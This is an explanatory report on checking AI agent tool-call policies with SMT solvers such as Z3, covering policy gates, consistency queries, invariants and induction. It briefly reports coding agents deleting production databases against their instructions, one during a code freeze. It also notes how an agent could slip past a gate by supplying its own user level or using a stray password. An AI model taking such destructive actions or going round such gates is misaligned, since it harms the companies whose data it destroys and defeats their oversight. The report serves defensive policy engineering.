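# Checking AI agent safety policies for logical consistency with SMT solvers such as Z3

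## Agents, policies and SMT solvers

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may contain numbers, strings and other types of data. Engineers have long used these solvers to find errors in hardware and software, and some developers now apply them to the safety policies of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling software tools, usually over many steps, and its policy is the set of rules for which calls it may make and under what circumstances. If the rules are conditions on named variables, a solver can check every case those variables describe before anyone deploys the agent.

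For example, an agent in a small company's back office might be able to read, write and delete customer records and send payments. Each time it acts, the model emits a tool call, a request to run one tool with given arguments, such as PAY with a recipient and an amount. The company wants two rules: only users at level 4 or 5 may have the agent delete records, and a payment above $1,000 also needs a user at one of those levels.

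### A rule in the prompt and a rule in a gate

The easiest way to impose these rules is to write them in the agent's prompt. The model receives them as text, along with the user's request and any tool outputs. They affect what the model is likely to write next, but no program compares the user's level with 4.

Models usually follow written instructions, but not always. In spring 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, as Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. A year earlier, an agent on the Replit platform deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody was supposed to change anything, according to Fortune (2025). These two anecdotes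 give no failure rate, and both rest largely on what the affected users told the press, but they show that a written instruction can fail to prevent serious damage.

A gate is a program outside the language model that checks each tool call against the policy and allows or blocks it. If the back-office agent's model emits a call to PAY with an amount of 1,800, the gate would read the tool's name and the amount, take the user's level from the login session, evaluate the rules, and either forward the call or return a refusal. *Sapien* (2026), a research prototype of such a policy engine, connects to the software around an agent at three points: when a user's request arrives, before each proposed tool call, and after an allowed call returns its result.

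CSL-Core, an open-source project, combines a gate with a solver. The sample policy on its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, covers half of the back-office agent. It declares an action that is READ, WRITE or DELETE and a user level from 0 to 5, and it requires level 4 for a deletion. The project claims on the same page that a model behind its gate "simply cannot violate" the rules. That is true only of calls that pass through the gate, and only if the values the gate reads are correct. If the agent could fill in the user's level itself, or reach the database with a stray password, it could still break the rules.

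### Checking rules, calls and plans

A gate enforces whatever rules it holds, even bad ones. If a colleague adds a rule that only the support desk, levels 0 to 3, may delete records, the new rule and the existing one may each look sensible alone, but together they let nobody delete anything. The gate will then refuse every deletion without any sign that the policy is at fault. Similar dead ends occur in practice. *NOMOS* (2026), a compiler that turns written policies into tool-call gates, found eight conditions in an airline policy and one in a retail policy that read an argument the tool did not accept, so the gate would have blocked the call permanently. *NOMOS* catches these errors by comparing lists of names, without a solver. Detecting a clash between numeric ranges, like the one over user levels, requires more than comparing names.

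This report covers checking an agent's rules against one another before deployment, which differs from checking a tool call at run time. At run time every variable already has a value; for example, the action is PAY, the amount is 1,800 and the level is 2. The gate puts these values into the rules and computes true or false, which needs no solver. Before deployment no variable has a value, so the check has to cover all possible values at once. Oracle, a vendor of such systems, also treats policy authoring and run-time enforcement as tasks with different requirements. The two still depend on each other, because without a gate to enforce the rules, a proof about them has no bearing on what the agent does.

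Some systems check a third thing, the agent's plan or the code it intends to run. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan in a small formal language, and a verifier checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. In one example, the agent plans to look up an airline booking, compute the hours since the customer made it, and cancel it if the result is 24 or fewer. The airline's policy also requires checking that the customer has not yet flown any of the flights. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it and the agent has to repair it.

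He and colleagues still keep a monitor that checks every call at run time, because the verifier may run out of attempts before it has proved everything, and the model that carries out the plan may depart from it. Neither the verifier nor the monitor checks whether the policy itself makes sense, so a plan can pass both even when the rules are contradictory or careless.

The evidence can concern three separate claims: that the rules are consistent, that something enforces them, and that the agent's real effects are safe. Running a solver on the policy can support only the first, and some forms of consistency are stronger than others.

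### From SAT to SMT

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is an older and simpler problem than SMT. A formula contains variables joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and the problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values makes the whole formula true. For example, ¬p ∧ (p ∨ q) is true when p is false and q is true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method is fast on every formula. But De Moura and Bjørner (2011) reported in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications* that SAT solvers of the time could, in practice, check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

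Most of those solvers search by guessing a value for a variable, working out what else that value forces, and going back to change a guess when they reach a contradiction. Much of their speed comes from working out the forced values. For example, if a formula requires p ∨ q and the search has already made p false, then q has to be true, so the solver doesn't need to guess it.

Policies contain amounts and levels as well as yes-or-no facts, and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handles both. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett and Tinelli, 2018) defines SMT as the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true under a given background theory. The theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤, for instance as their ordinary meaning on the integers. The smallest statements in the formula, such as "amount ≤ 1000", are called atoms.

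Translating the back-office policy is then fairly mechanical. Each variable gets a type and a range: the action is one of READ, WRITE, DELETE and PAY, the level is an integer from 0 to 5, and the amount is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10,000. A state constraint of the form "when the action is DELETE, the level is at least 4" becomes

¬(action = DELETE) ∨ level ≥ 4

which is false for exactly one kind of case, a deletion on behalf of someone below level 4. The policy permits a case if every rule comes out true in it.

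Given such a formula, the solver returns one of three answers:

- *Satisfiable*: some assignment of values makes the formula true, and the solver can print it.
- *Unsatisfiable*: no assignment does. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that already contradict one another. This is what makes the answer useful to a policy author, who with two hundred rules needs to know which three are in conflict. The core may include more constraints than necessary, since, as cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* warns, solvers try to keep it small without guaranteeing that it is minimal.
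- *Unknown*: the solver's method does not cover this class of formula completely, or the solver ran out of time or memory. An unknown is no evidence in either direction.

### How the search works

Suppose the finance team wants to be sure that no user at level 2 or below can get a payment above $5,000 past the policy. The standard move is to give the solver the opposite: a permitted payment that is above $5,000 and comes from level 2 or below. If that is unsatisfiable, the team has its proof. For a payment, the company's rule amounts to "the amount is at most 1,000 or the level is at least 4", so the formula has four atoms:

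(amount ≤ 1000 ∨ level ≥ 4) ∧ amount > 5000 ∧ level ≤ 2

The solver labels the atoms, in order, with the Boolean variables a, b, c and d, and passes (a ∨ b) ∧ c ∧ d to a SAT search that has no access to what the letters stand for. A second component, the theory solver, handles arithmetic, but only for lists of conditions with no "or". The SAT search and the theory solver then run alternately.

1. The atoms c and d stand alone, so both must be true. The search guesses that a is true and b is false, which satisfies the Boolean formula. The arithmetic solver receives this proposal and rejects it, because no amount is both at most 1,000 and above 5,000. It names a and c as the cause. The search adds a new clause, ¬a ∨ ¬c.
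2. Since c is true, a must now be false, and (a ∨ b) then forces b to be true. The arithmetic solver rejects this as well: no level is both at least 4 and at most 2. The search adds ¬b ∨ ¬d.
3. Now c forces a to be false and d forces b to be false, yet (a ∨ b) needs one of them. There is no guess left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The learned clauses are facts of arithmetic, so adding them can never discard a real solution. It also matters that the arithmetic solver identifies a small cause of failure. If it had rejected the first proposal only as a whole, the search could have next proposed a, b, c and d all true, which fails for the same reason. De Moura and Bjørner note that, in general, smaller explanations may cut the search space drastically. They also note that the process always ends, because a formula has finitely many atoms and so yields finitely many such clauses.

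If someone mistyped the rule as "level ≥ 2" instead of "level ≥ 4", the first proposal would still fail. The second requires a level that is at least 2 and at most 2. Level 2 meets both conditions, so the solver returns satisfiable with an assignment such as level = 2 and amount = 5001. This assignment is a counterexample, a concrete case that the policy permits but the finance team wanted to forbid.

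This architecture is called DPLL(T). Barrett and Tinelli explain that the letters DPLL stand for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the predecessor of the Boolean search, and T stands for the chosen theory. Real solvers interleave the two parts more tightly than the three steps above. In *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues trace the formula (x > 0 ∨ y > 0) ∧ x + y < 0. Once the search guesses that x is positive, the arithmetic solver can deduce that y is not, so the search avoids a wrong guess. In the payment example, the solver could likewise deduce from c that a is false and skip the first proposal.

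### Z3, cvc5 and SMT-LIB

Z3 is the solver that recurs most often in work on agent policies. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner presented it in 2008 at Microsoft Research, which built it mainly for verifying and analysing software, and Microsoft opened its source code in 2015. Its best-known academic counterpart is cvc5, released in 2022 by a group centred on Stanford University and the University of Iowa, and the latest in a family of solvers called the Cooperating Validity Checker. Both read SMT-LIB, a common input language that grew out of a community effort to standardise solvers and collect test problems for them. In SMT-LIB the finance team's question looks like this:

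```
(declare-const level Int)
(declare-const amount Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 level) (<= level 5)))
(assert (and (<= 0 amount) (<= amount 10000)))
(assert (or (<= amount 1000) (>= level 4)))
(assert (> amount 5000))
(assert (<= level 2))
(check-sat)
```

The two declarations introduce the variables, the first two assertions set their ranges, the third is the payment rule, and the last two describe the forbidden case. The solver returns `unsat`. With the mistyped rule it would return `sat`, and the command `get-model` would print the variables' values. Solver manuals call such an assignment a "model", which is unrelated to language models.

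### Proof and testing

The declared ranges of the back-office policy contain four actions, six levels and 10,001 amounts, or 240,024 cases. A script could try them all. Adding one more variable, such as the total already paid that day, from 0 to 100,000, raises the number to about 24 billion. Each clause the solver learns rules out a whole region of cases, so it does not have to check them one at a time. In the worked example, two rejections ruled out every amount and every level. An unsatisfiable answer therefore covers the full declared range, including cases that nobody wrote a test for.

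Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a Z3-based checker for the company's Common Expression Language, in which engineers write short policy conditions. It describes a guardrail whose author assumed that every network request uses a port above 1024 or a port no higher than 80. Tests on ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all pass, but the solver returned port 81 as a counterexample. Google worries that AI agents now draft such policies themselves and may fit them to the existing tests, which seems a good reason to want a check that doesn't depend on those tests. Google's promise of "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" overstates what the checker can do, since Google also mentions depth limits for nested data and a verdict of "Inconclusive" when an issue depends on a function that the checker cannot interpret.

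Even a complete proof covers only the formal model, meaning the variables, ranges and rules given to the solver. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate this with a routine that searches a sorted list by adding two positions and halving the sum. With ordinary integers, the midpoint of two valid positions is always valid. With the 32-bit integers that many programs use, adding two positions of 2³⁰ gives a number too large to store, which wraps round to a negative one, and the routine reads outside the list. A solver finds this error only if the model specifies 32-bit integers. The payment policy can have a similar mismatch. If the policy counts in dollars and the payment tool counts in cents, the solver's answer is still correct for the model, but the limit is wrong by a factor of one hundred. A single test payment would probably expose this mistake.

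## What a solver can prove about a single decision

In the policies that are simplest to check, the decision on each tool call depends only on its arguments and the circumstances at that moment, not on earlier calls. CSL-Core, the open-source project whose sample policy requires level 4 for a deletion, mostly uses rules of this kind. Readers can use its code and documentation to trace a rule from its text to the gate's decision and see where the solver is used.

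### From policy text to verdict

In CSL-Core's language, the back-office company's deletion rule looks like this:

```
DOMAIN BackOffice {
  VARIABLES {
    action: {"READ", "WRITE", "DELETE"}
    level: 0..5
  }
  STATE_CONSTRAINT senior_delete {
    WHEN action == "DELETE"
    THEN level >= 4
  }
}
```

CSL-Core's *CSL Parser* splits this text into keywords, names, numbers and strings, and builds a syntax tree in which each state constraint has a condition (the WHEN part) and an obligation (the THEN part). A constraint that lacks either part produces an error.

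A validation step then checks names and types. According to CSL-Core's syntax specification, rules may use only variables that the policy declares, and each declaration gives a range of numbers, a list of values, or a general type such as Int or BOOLEAN. Rules can use arithmetic and four built-in functions (length, maximum, minimum and absolute value), but no other functions.

The verifier can now translate the rule into a formula. WHEN and THEN become an implication:

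action = DELETE → level ≥ 4

This is equivalent to ¬(action = DELETE) ∨ level ≥ 4. In a THEN part, MUST BE means "equals" and MUST NOT BE means "does not equal". A rule that starts with ALWAYS has a condition that is true in every case. Z3 then checks the formulas. If it finds no fault, the compiler turns the rules into small Python objects, which the gate evaluates for each call. The gate doesn't need Z3, as CSL-Core's introduction explains.

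Z3 cannot detect a mistake that happens before it runs. For example, the specification describes MAY BE as permissive, with no logical effect, but the parser stores "amount MAY BE <= 1000" as the limit "amount <= 1000". The parser also accepts a constraint with two THEN lines but keeps only the last one. An author who wrote "level >= 4" and then "approval MUST BE YES" under one WHEN would get a gate that checks only the approval. Z3 would not flag this, because the stored rules don't contradict each other.

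The rules also have two translations, one into formulas for Z3 and one into Python for the gate, and a proof about the formulas applies to the gate only if the two agree. Decimal numbers are a likely source of disagreement. Z3's real numbers are exact, so 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 is true, but in Python's floating-point arithmetic the sum is slightly above 0.3, so the comparison is false. CSL-Core's *Chimera Core Test Suite* includes tests of the verification logic. For a small policy, it would be more convincing to run the gate on every possible case and compare its verdicts with the solver's.

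The introduction to CSL-Core lists three checks: whether a rule can never trigger, whether two rules conflict, and whether one rule makes another obsolete. The verification tool's documentation on Glama, a directory of tools for AI assistants, covers a newer release and lists four: reachability, internal consistency, pairwise conflicts and policy-wide conflicts. The newer list does not mention obsolete rules, and neither document gives the formulas for its checks.

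If the check fails, the policy does not compile, although CSL-Core's *CLI Reference* documents a flag that skips the check. If the check passes, the tool prints "Mathematically Consistent", a message that could mean several things.

### Eighteen cases

Three actions and six levels make 18 cases, few enough to check by hand. Call the company's existing rule, that a deletion needs level 4 or more, rule 1. Then suppose a colleague adds the support-desk rule from earlier as rule 2, so that a deletion needs level 3 or less. The numbers of permitted cases are:

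| Action | Rule 1 alone | Rule 2 alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| WRITE | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| DELETE | 2 (levels 4 and 5) | 4 (levels 0 to 3) | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 12 |

The two rules together still permit 12 cases, so Z3 returns satisfiable for the policy as a whole, perhaps with READ at level 0 as its assignment. Yet nobody can delete anything. The fault appears only when the query also requires a deletion:

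```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-datatypes ((Action 0)) (((READ) (WRITE) (DELETE))))
(declare-const action Action)
(declare-const level Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 level) (<= level 5)))
(assert (! (=> (= action DELETE) (>= level 4)) :named r1))
(assert (! (=> (= action DELETE) (<= level 3)) :named r2))
(check-sat)
(push 1)
(assert (= action DELETE))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
(pop 1)
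```

Here `=>` is implication, `:named` labels a rule, and `push` and `pop` enclose a temporary assertion. The first check returns `sat` and the second returns `unsat`. The next command prints the unsatisfiable core, r1 and r2.

One way to obtain a core is to give each rule a Boolean switch and have the solver assume that every switch is on. If the rules contradict one another, the solver can return a small set of switches that cannot all be on. The Z3 interface of CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems, uses assumptions this way. In the deletion example, the core must contain both rules, since either one alone would still permit some deletions.

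The policy as a whole is satisfiable because an if-then rule is true whenever its condition is false. For example, a read satisfies every rule that applies only to deletions. So if every rule in a policy applies only to risky actions, and the agent has at least one harmless action, the policy is satisfiable even if the rules contradict each other.

CSL-Core would probably reject rules 1 and 2 anyway. Its introduction gives an example of a contradiction in which two rules share a condition, but one requires a value below 100 and the other a value above 200. Rules 1 and 2 have the same form. The natural way to check such a pair is to assume that both conditions hold and test whether both obligations can hold too.

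Testing pairs can miss conflicts, though. Suppose each deletion has an approver, who is NOBODY, MANAGER or AUDITOR, and three departments each add a rule that excludes a different one of these values for deletions. Every pair of rules passes because it leaves one possible approver, but the three rules together leave none, so deletions are impossible again. A plain check of the whole policy also passes, because reads and writes can still satisfy it. Adding action = DELETE to the whole policy before checking it finds the conflict. Checking each action this way also takes fewer checks than testing pairs, since a policy with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, but the agent may have only a few dozen actions.

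The pairwise query can also raise false alarms. Suppose someone restates rule 1 as "when the level is 3 or less, the action must not be DELETE." This version forbids the same four cases as the original. But when both rules' conditions hold, the action is DELETE and the level is at most 3, so both obligations fail and the query reports a conflict between equivalent rules. CSL-Core's documentation leaves out the formulas that would show whether it has this problem.

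The pairwise query goes wrong here because it treats the action like any other variable. The agent chooses its action but not the user's level or the other circumstances. A useful definition of consistency has to distinguish the action from the circumstances.

### Three strengths of consistency

Let a stand for the action and x for the circumstances, and let P(a, x) be true when the case satisfies every rule. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", always within the declared ranges. A "consistent" policy could then have any of these properties:

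- *Some permitted case*, ∃a ∃x P(a, x): the rules leave at least one case.
- *No dead actions*, ∀a ∃x P(a, x): the policy permits every action in at least one circumstance.
- *No dead ends*, ∀x ∃a P(a, x): every circumstance leaves the agent at least one permitted action.

Either of the properties about dead actions and dead ends guarantees some permitted case, but neither guarantees the other.

A plain satisfiability check proves only that the policy permits at least one case. An empty policy has no rules to violate, so it passes, and the gate would let through all 18 cases. A policy with two ALWAYS rules, one requiring the action to be READ and the other requiring level 5, also passes, though it permits only one of the 18. An unsatisfiable result is more informative, because it means the gate would refuse every call.

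Checking for dead actions takes one query per action. Rules 1 and 2 fail this check for DELETE, but they have no dead ends because everyone can still read.

A policy can also leave the agent with no permitted action in one situation, even though it permits each action in some other situation. Suppose the company drops rule 2, adds an action called REPORT, and writes two rules for security incidents. While an incident is open, the agent may only REPORT, so that it doesn't disturb the evidence. A report needs a user at level 4 or more, because it goes to an outside regulator. The policy now permits every action in some situation: reads and writes when there is no incident, deletions when there is no incident and the user is senior, and reports whenever the user is senior. But if an incident is open and the user is at level 2, the first new rule excludes everything except REPORT and the second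 excludes REPORT, so the gate refuses every call the agent could make.

To find such a case, the solver has to look for circumstances in which the policy forbids every action: ∃x ∀a ¬P(a, x). With four actions, the author can get rid of the ∀ by writing out each action in turn. The policy forbids READ and WRITE when an incident is open, DELETE when an incident is open or the level is at most 3, and REPORT when the level is at most 3. A dead end needs all of these at once:

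incident = open ∧ (incident = open ∨ level ≤ 3) ∧ level ≤ 3

This is satisfiable, for instance with an open incident and level 2. Four of the 12 combinations of level and incident status are dead ends.

The query is harder when actions take arguments. If one of the actions is PAY, forbidding it means forbidding every possible amount, and listing 10,001 amounts is impractical. Z3 accepts formulas that use ∀ instead, but they are generally harder to solve and more likely to end in "unknown". A simple workaround is to choose one harmless action, such as handing the task to a person, and prove that the policy always permits it. That query contains no ∀, and if the proof succeeds, there are no dead ends.

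A dead end, where the policy refuses every action, may be what the company wants if the agent can safely stop. In the incident example, however, it prevents a junior employee's agent from reporting the incident.

A policy can have all three properties and still be of little use. A policy that lets everyone read, but reserves writing and deleting for level 5, has no dead actions and no dead ends, yet it prevents the level 4 staff who are supposed to delete records from doing so. The company can guard against this by listing cases that the policy must permit, such as a deletion at level 4, and running them through the gate. These ordinary tests need no solver. The empty policy also has all three properties, because consistency only requires that the rules leave room for action and doesn't prevent them from permitting too much.

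### Queries about rules, invariants and versions

A policy author can check other properties by changing the formula given to the solver. In the table, D stands for the declared ranges and P for all the rules together. Rule i has condition Cᵢ and obligation Oᵢ. The invariant I is a condition that should hold in every permitted case.

| Question | Formula | What "unsatisfiable" establishes | What a returned assignment shows |
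|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy permit anything? | D ∧ P | The policy forbids every case | One permitted case |
| Does it ever permit action k? | D ∧ P ∧ action = k | Action k is dead | A case in which the policy permits k |
| Are there dead ends? | D ∧ ¬P for each action in turn | Every circumstance leaves a permitted action | Circumstances in which the gate refuses everything |
| Can rule i ever apply? | D ∧ Cᵢ | The rule's condition never holds | A case to which the rule applies |
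| Does rule i change anything? | D ∧ the other rules ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Oᵢ | Removing the rule alters no verdict | A case that only this rule forbids |
| Are there uncovered cases? | D ∧ ¬C₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cₙ | At least one rule applies to every case | A case to which no rule applies |
| Can a permitted case violate I? | D ∧ P ∧ ¬I | I holds in every permitted case | A counterexample |
| Does the new version permit more? | D ∧ P(new) ∧ ¬P(old) | The new version permits nothing that the old one forbade | A newly permitted case |

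Suppose the company declares that payments range from 0 to 10,000 dollars and writes a rule for payments above 10,000. The solver correctly reports that the rule can never apply, but the mistake may well be in the declared range. If the payment tool accepts larger amounts, deleting the rule would make the policy worse by removing the rule written for those payments.

A stricter version of this query adds P, so it looks for a *permitted* case to which the rule applies. Rules 1 and 2 pass the version in the table, since the action can be DELETE, but fail the stricter one. The three rules about approvers behave the same way, so CSL-Core's reachability check would catch them only if it takes the other rules into account. The drawback of the stricter query is that some prohibitions fail it by design. For example, a rule with the condition "the action is DELETE and the database is live" and the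 obligation "the action is not DELETE" never applies to a permitted case.

A rule is redundant if the other rules make it unnecessary. If rule 1 already requires level 4 for a deletion, another rule that requires level 2 changes nothing. When two rules are identical, each is redundant given the other, so the author should delete one and then repeat the query. If the remaining rules contradict one another, any rule checked against them looks redundant, because they leave no permitted cases for it to forbid. An author may also want to keep a redundant rule in case someone later weakens rule 1.

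The sample payment policy in CSL-Core's syntax specification has an uncovered case. It limits transfers by BASIC customers to 1,000 and refunds to 5,000. No rule applies to a transfer by a PREMIUM customer, so the gate would allow one up to the declared maximum of 50,000. The author may have intended this, but we can't tell from the policy. Newer releases of CSL-Core include a tool that reports which variables have constraints. This is a much weaker check. The sample policy's rules mention all three variables, so the report could look complete despite the gap.

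The coverage query in the table never finds a gap once a policy contains a rule that applies to every case, even if no rule limits the size of a payment. An early release on PyPI includes a pattern for such a rule, an ALWAYS rule that bans a sanctioned country. The query works better when the author restricts it to one kind of rule, for example by checking whether every transfer is subject to some limit on its amount.

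The solver can prove the most about safety by checking invariants. The company might require that nobody below level 4 ever has a record deleted. If someone mistypes rule 1 as "level >= 3", the solver returns a deletion at level 3 as a counterexample. In a published sample, Google's checker returned an unapproved privileged request to a production system. The author has to write the invariant independently of the rules, because an invariant copied from the mistyped rule would contain the same mistake and the proof would succeed without catching it.

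An invariant can also hold only because the policy permits no cases to which it applies. Rules 1 and 2 together permit no deletions, so Z3 can prove that the chief executive approves every deletion. Any invariant about permitted cases can be proved this way if the policy permits none. To rule this out, the author should add a query to check that the policy permits at least one deletion.

A counterexample does not always reveal an error. In the early CSL-Core release's pattern for emergencies, an action called EMERGENCY is exempt from the normal rule but needs ten approvals. If an invariant applies the normal requirement to all actions, the solver may return an EMERGENCY action that has ten approvals but does not meet that requirement. Someone then has to decide whether to change the invariant or the policy. If the invariant covers only ordinary transfers, the proof succeeds even if EMERGENCY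 can move the same money, because the solver's only information about what an action does comes from the rules.

Comparing two versions of a policy doesn't require an invariant, only an old version that the company trusts. Suppose a colleague rewrites rule 1 the other way round but gets the boundary wrong: when the level is below 3, the action must not be DELETE. With the same declarations as before, the query is:

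```
(define-fun old_policy () Bool
  (=> (= action DELETE) (>= level 4)))
(define-fun new_policy () Bool
  (=> (< level 3) (not (= action DELETE))))
(assert new_policy)
(assert (not old_policy))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `sat`, and the only satisfying assignment is a deletion at level 3. Tests at levels 2 and 5 would have missed it. Swapping the two versions gives `unsat`, so the rewrite doesn't forbid anything that the old rule permitted. If both queries returned `unsat`, the two versions would be equivalent, even if their wording differed.

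The policy editor in CSL-Core's newer releases instead replays recorded decisions against the changed policy. This shows how an edit would have affected real work, which the solver can't do, but replay will miss the mistake if the log contains no deletion at level 3. The solver's comparison requires both versions to use the same variables and values. If the new version adds an action called ARCHIVE, the policy's author first has to state whether the old version permitted it.

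CSL-Core's parser accepts a block of named invariants, but the four Z3 checks in its documentation do not explicitly include an invariant query or a comparison of versions. The project uses a separate tool to check safety properties over sequences of states.

### Default-deny languages

CSL-Core's rules can only forbid, and the gate permits any case that violates none of them. In the sample policy on PyPI, a level 1 user can read even though no rule mentions reading. Other policy languages start from the opposite default. They refuse every request unless some rule permits it, and a prohibition beats a permission when both apply. Cedar, Amazon's language for access control, works this way. If p₁ to pₘ are the conditions of the permissions and f₁ to fₖ those of the prohibitions, then

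allowed = (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₖ)

This formula gives every case exactly one verdict. Two rules can favor opposite verdicts, but the policy as a whole can't contradict itself, so a search for contradictions among the rules won't find any.

The underlying mistakes are still possible, however. In a default-deny language, rule 1 might become a permission to delete at level 4 or above, and rule 2 a prohibition on deleting at level 4 or above. The prohibition wins every time, so again nobody can delete anything. What was a contradiction in CSL-Core has become a permission that never takes effect. To find it, the author checks each permission against all the prohibitions:

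D ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₖ

A permission is suspicious if the prohibitions cover it completely, because it is then dead and never allows anything. A solver can check for this by searching for a request that meets the permission's conditions but not those of any prohibition. If the search is unsatisfiable, the permission is dead, and if the prohibitions are labeled, the unsat core shows which ones are responsible. Partial overlap is usually fine because policy writers use it to express exceptions, such as permitting payments to suppliers but prohibiting payments to suppliers in one country.

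The default also changes the effect of an omission. An empty default-deny policy refuses all 18 cases, and any action the author forgot stays blocked. Someone will probably complain about the blocked action, which is a safer way to discover the omission than finding that the agent has deleted a database. But default-deny doesn't help with a faulty prohibition. If a typo prevents a prohibition from ever applying, every permission it was meant to restrict takes effect in full.

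Default-deny also differs from failing closed, which is how CSL-Core describes its gate. According to its *CLI Reference*, the gate by default blocks a call if a value that a rule needs is missing or has the wrong type. This doesn't block a complete, well-formed call that no rule covers.

Suppose the software around the agent passes the action as "delete" in lower case, while the policy has it in capitals. None of the solver's 18 cases includes this value. Unless something rejects values outside the declared list, the condition of rule 1 is false and the deletion goes through. A default-deny policy would refuse the call, since no permission covers "delete" in lower case. CSL-Core's newer releases handle this problem outside the solver. They use different capitalisations and unknown values to test the code that fills in the variables, and they deny any tool that this code does not cover.

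## What a solver can prove about sequences of actions, and what it cannot decide

A policy can be correct for each tool call and still allow a sequence of calls that it should forbid. The back-office company's rule caps each payment at $1,000 for a user below level 4. Suppose the finance team took this to mean that such a user's agent can pay out at most $1,000 a day. The rule is amount ≤ 1000, but the intended invariant is total ≤ 1000, where total is what the agent has paid since midnight.

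### Two payments of 900

To check the invariant over two payments, the formula needs a separate copy of each variable for each moment. Here `total0` is the total at the start of the day, and `total1` and `total2` are the totals after the first and second payments:

```
(declare-const total0 Int)
(declare-const total1 Int)
(declare-const total2 Int)
(declare-const amount1 Int)
(declare-const amount2 Int)
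(assert (= total0 0))
(assert (and (<= 0 amount1) (<= amount1 1000)))
(assert (= total1 (+ total0 amount1)))
(assert (and (<= 0 amount2) (<= amount2 1000)))
(assert (= total2 (+ total1 amount2)))
(assert (or (> total1 1000) (> total2 1000)))
(check-sat)
```

The last assertion describes a broken invariant. The first payment can't break it, because `total1` equals `amount1`, which is at most 1,000. So the solver has to find two allowed amounts whose sum, `total2`, exceeds 1,000. Two payments of 900 work, since they take the total from 0 to 900 to 1,800, though Z3 might print another pair, such as 1,000 and 1. The counterexample is now a trace, which is a sequence of calls with the states between them. If the formula had covered only the first payment, the solver would have returned `unsat` and the policy would have passed.

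The repaired rule permits a payment only if total + amount ≤ 1000. After a payment of 900, the agent can pay at most another 100. The gate now has to store the total and update it after every payment, which it didn't need to do when each rule concerned a single call.

### Proof by induction

With the repaired rule, the two-payment query is unsatisfiable, but this result does not cover longer sequences of payments. Induction uses two queries to cover any number of calls.

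The base case holds because the formula for the invariant failing at the start of the day, total = 0 ∧ total > 1000, is unsatisfiable.

The step asks whether one permitted call can take the agent from a total that respects the invariant to one that doesn't. Writing total′ for the total after the call, the query is:

total ≤ 1000 ∧ [(action = PAY ∧ total + amount ≤ 1000 ∧ total′ = total + amount) ∨ (action ≠ PAY ∧ total′ = total)] ∧ total′ > 1000

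If the call is a payment, total′ equals a sum that the rule keeps at or below 1,000. For any other call, total′ equals the old total, which was at most 1,000 by assumption. The query is therefore unsatisfiable. The total starts the day within the limit and no permitted call can raise it above the limit, so the invariant holds however many calls the agent makes.

The inductive step begins from any total that satisfies the invariant, even one the agent could never reach, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the gate also stores the remaining budget, which starts at 1,000 and falls by the amount of each payment, and the rule is amount ≤ remaining. This policy is just as safe, but the solver may return a state with a total of 900, a remaining budget of 500 and a payment of 300. The agent can never reach that state, because the total and the remaining budget always add up to 1,000. The author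 has to add this fact and remaining ≥ 0 to the invariant for the step to succeed. Finding such missing facts is often the hard part of a proof by induction.

The proof also depends on how the formula models changes to the total. If refunds count as negative payments, a refund of 5,000 can allow a payment of 6,000 while the recorded total stays within the limit. The formula assumes that the gate handles one payment at a time, but two calls can arrive together.

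### Bounded search and model checking

The two-payment query is an example of bounded search, in which the author writes out the first k steps and the solver looks for a violation within them. The author doesn't have to devise an invariant, and every trace the solver returns starts from the real initial state. But the search doesn't check anything after step k. If the finance team had wanted a daily limit of $10,000, with the original cap of $1,000 per payment, the shortest violation would take eleven payments, and a search over ten steps would miss it.

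Exhaustive model checking instead lists every state the system can reach. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system's state changes from step to step. Its model checker, TLC, starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable from them until it finds no new ones. The repaired payment rule has 1,001 possible totals and 501,501 permitted combinations of a total and a payment, which a computer can check quickly. As with induction, the result holds for any number of steps, but the author doesn't have to strengthen the invariant. The drawback is that the number of states multiplies with each separate total, so if the company keeps totals for three users, there are about a billion combinations.

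CSL-Core can run TLC after its Z3 check. The demonstration on the project's PyPI page uses a policy with two agent tiers, three task types and six risk scores, and TLC confirms three properties over 144 states in about a second. For large numeric ranges the tool uses predicate abstraction, which replaces a variable's exact value with the truth of a few conditions on it, such as "the total is at most 500". This shrinks the search, but an abstract trace may combine steps that no real run could take in sequence. Policy authors should also check which state changes the tool assumed, because a WHEN/THEN rule describes one moment and doesn't determine what happens to the risk score afterwards.

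### Tether

For an agent that runs shell commands, the relevant history is often where data has been. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine for this case. In the main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory file over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The gate should allow the first upload and block the second, even though the commands are identical.

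Tether runs each command in a disposable sandbox, records its system calls, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. It assigns a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) to each file and to the agent's context, meaning what the model has read so far. A copied file's label is at least as restrictive as its source's. The sandbox's changes become permanent only if the policy permits all the actions.

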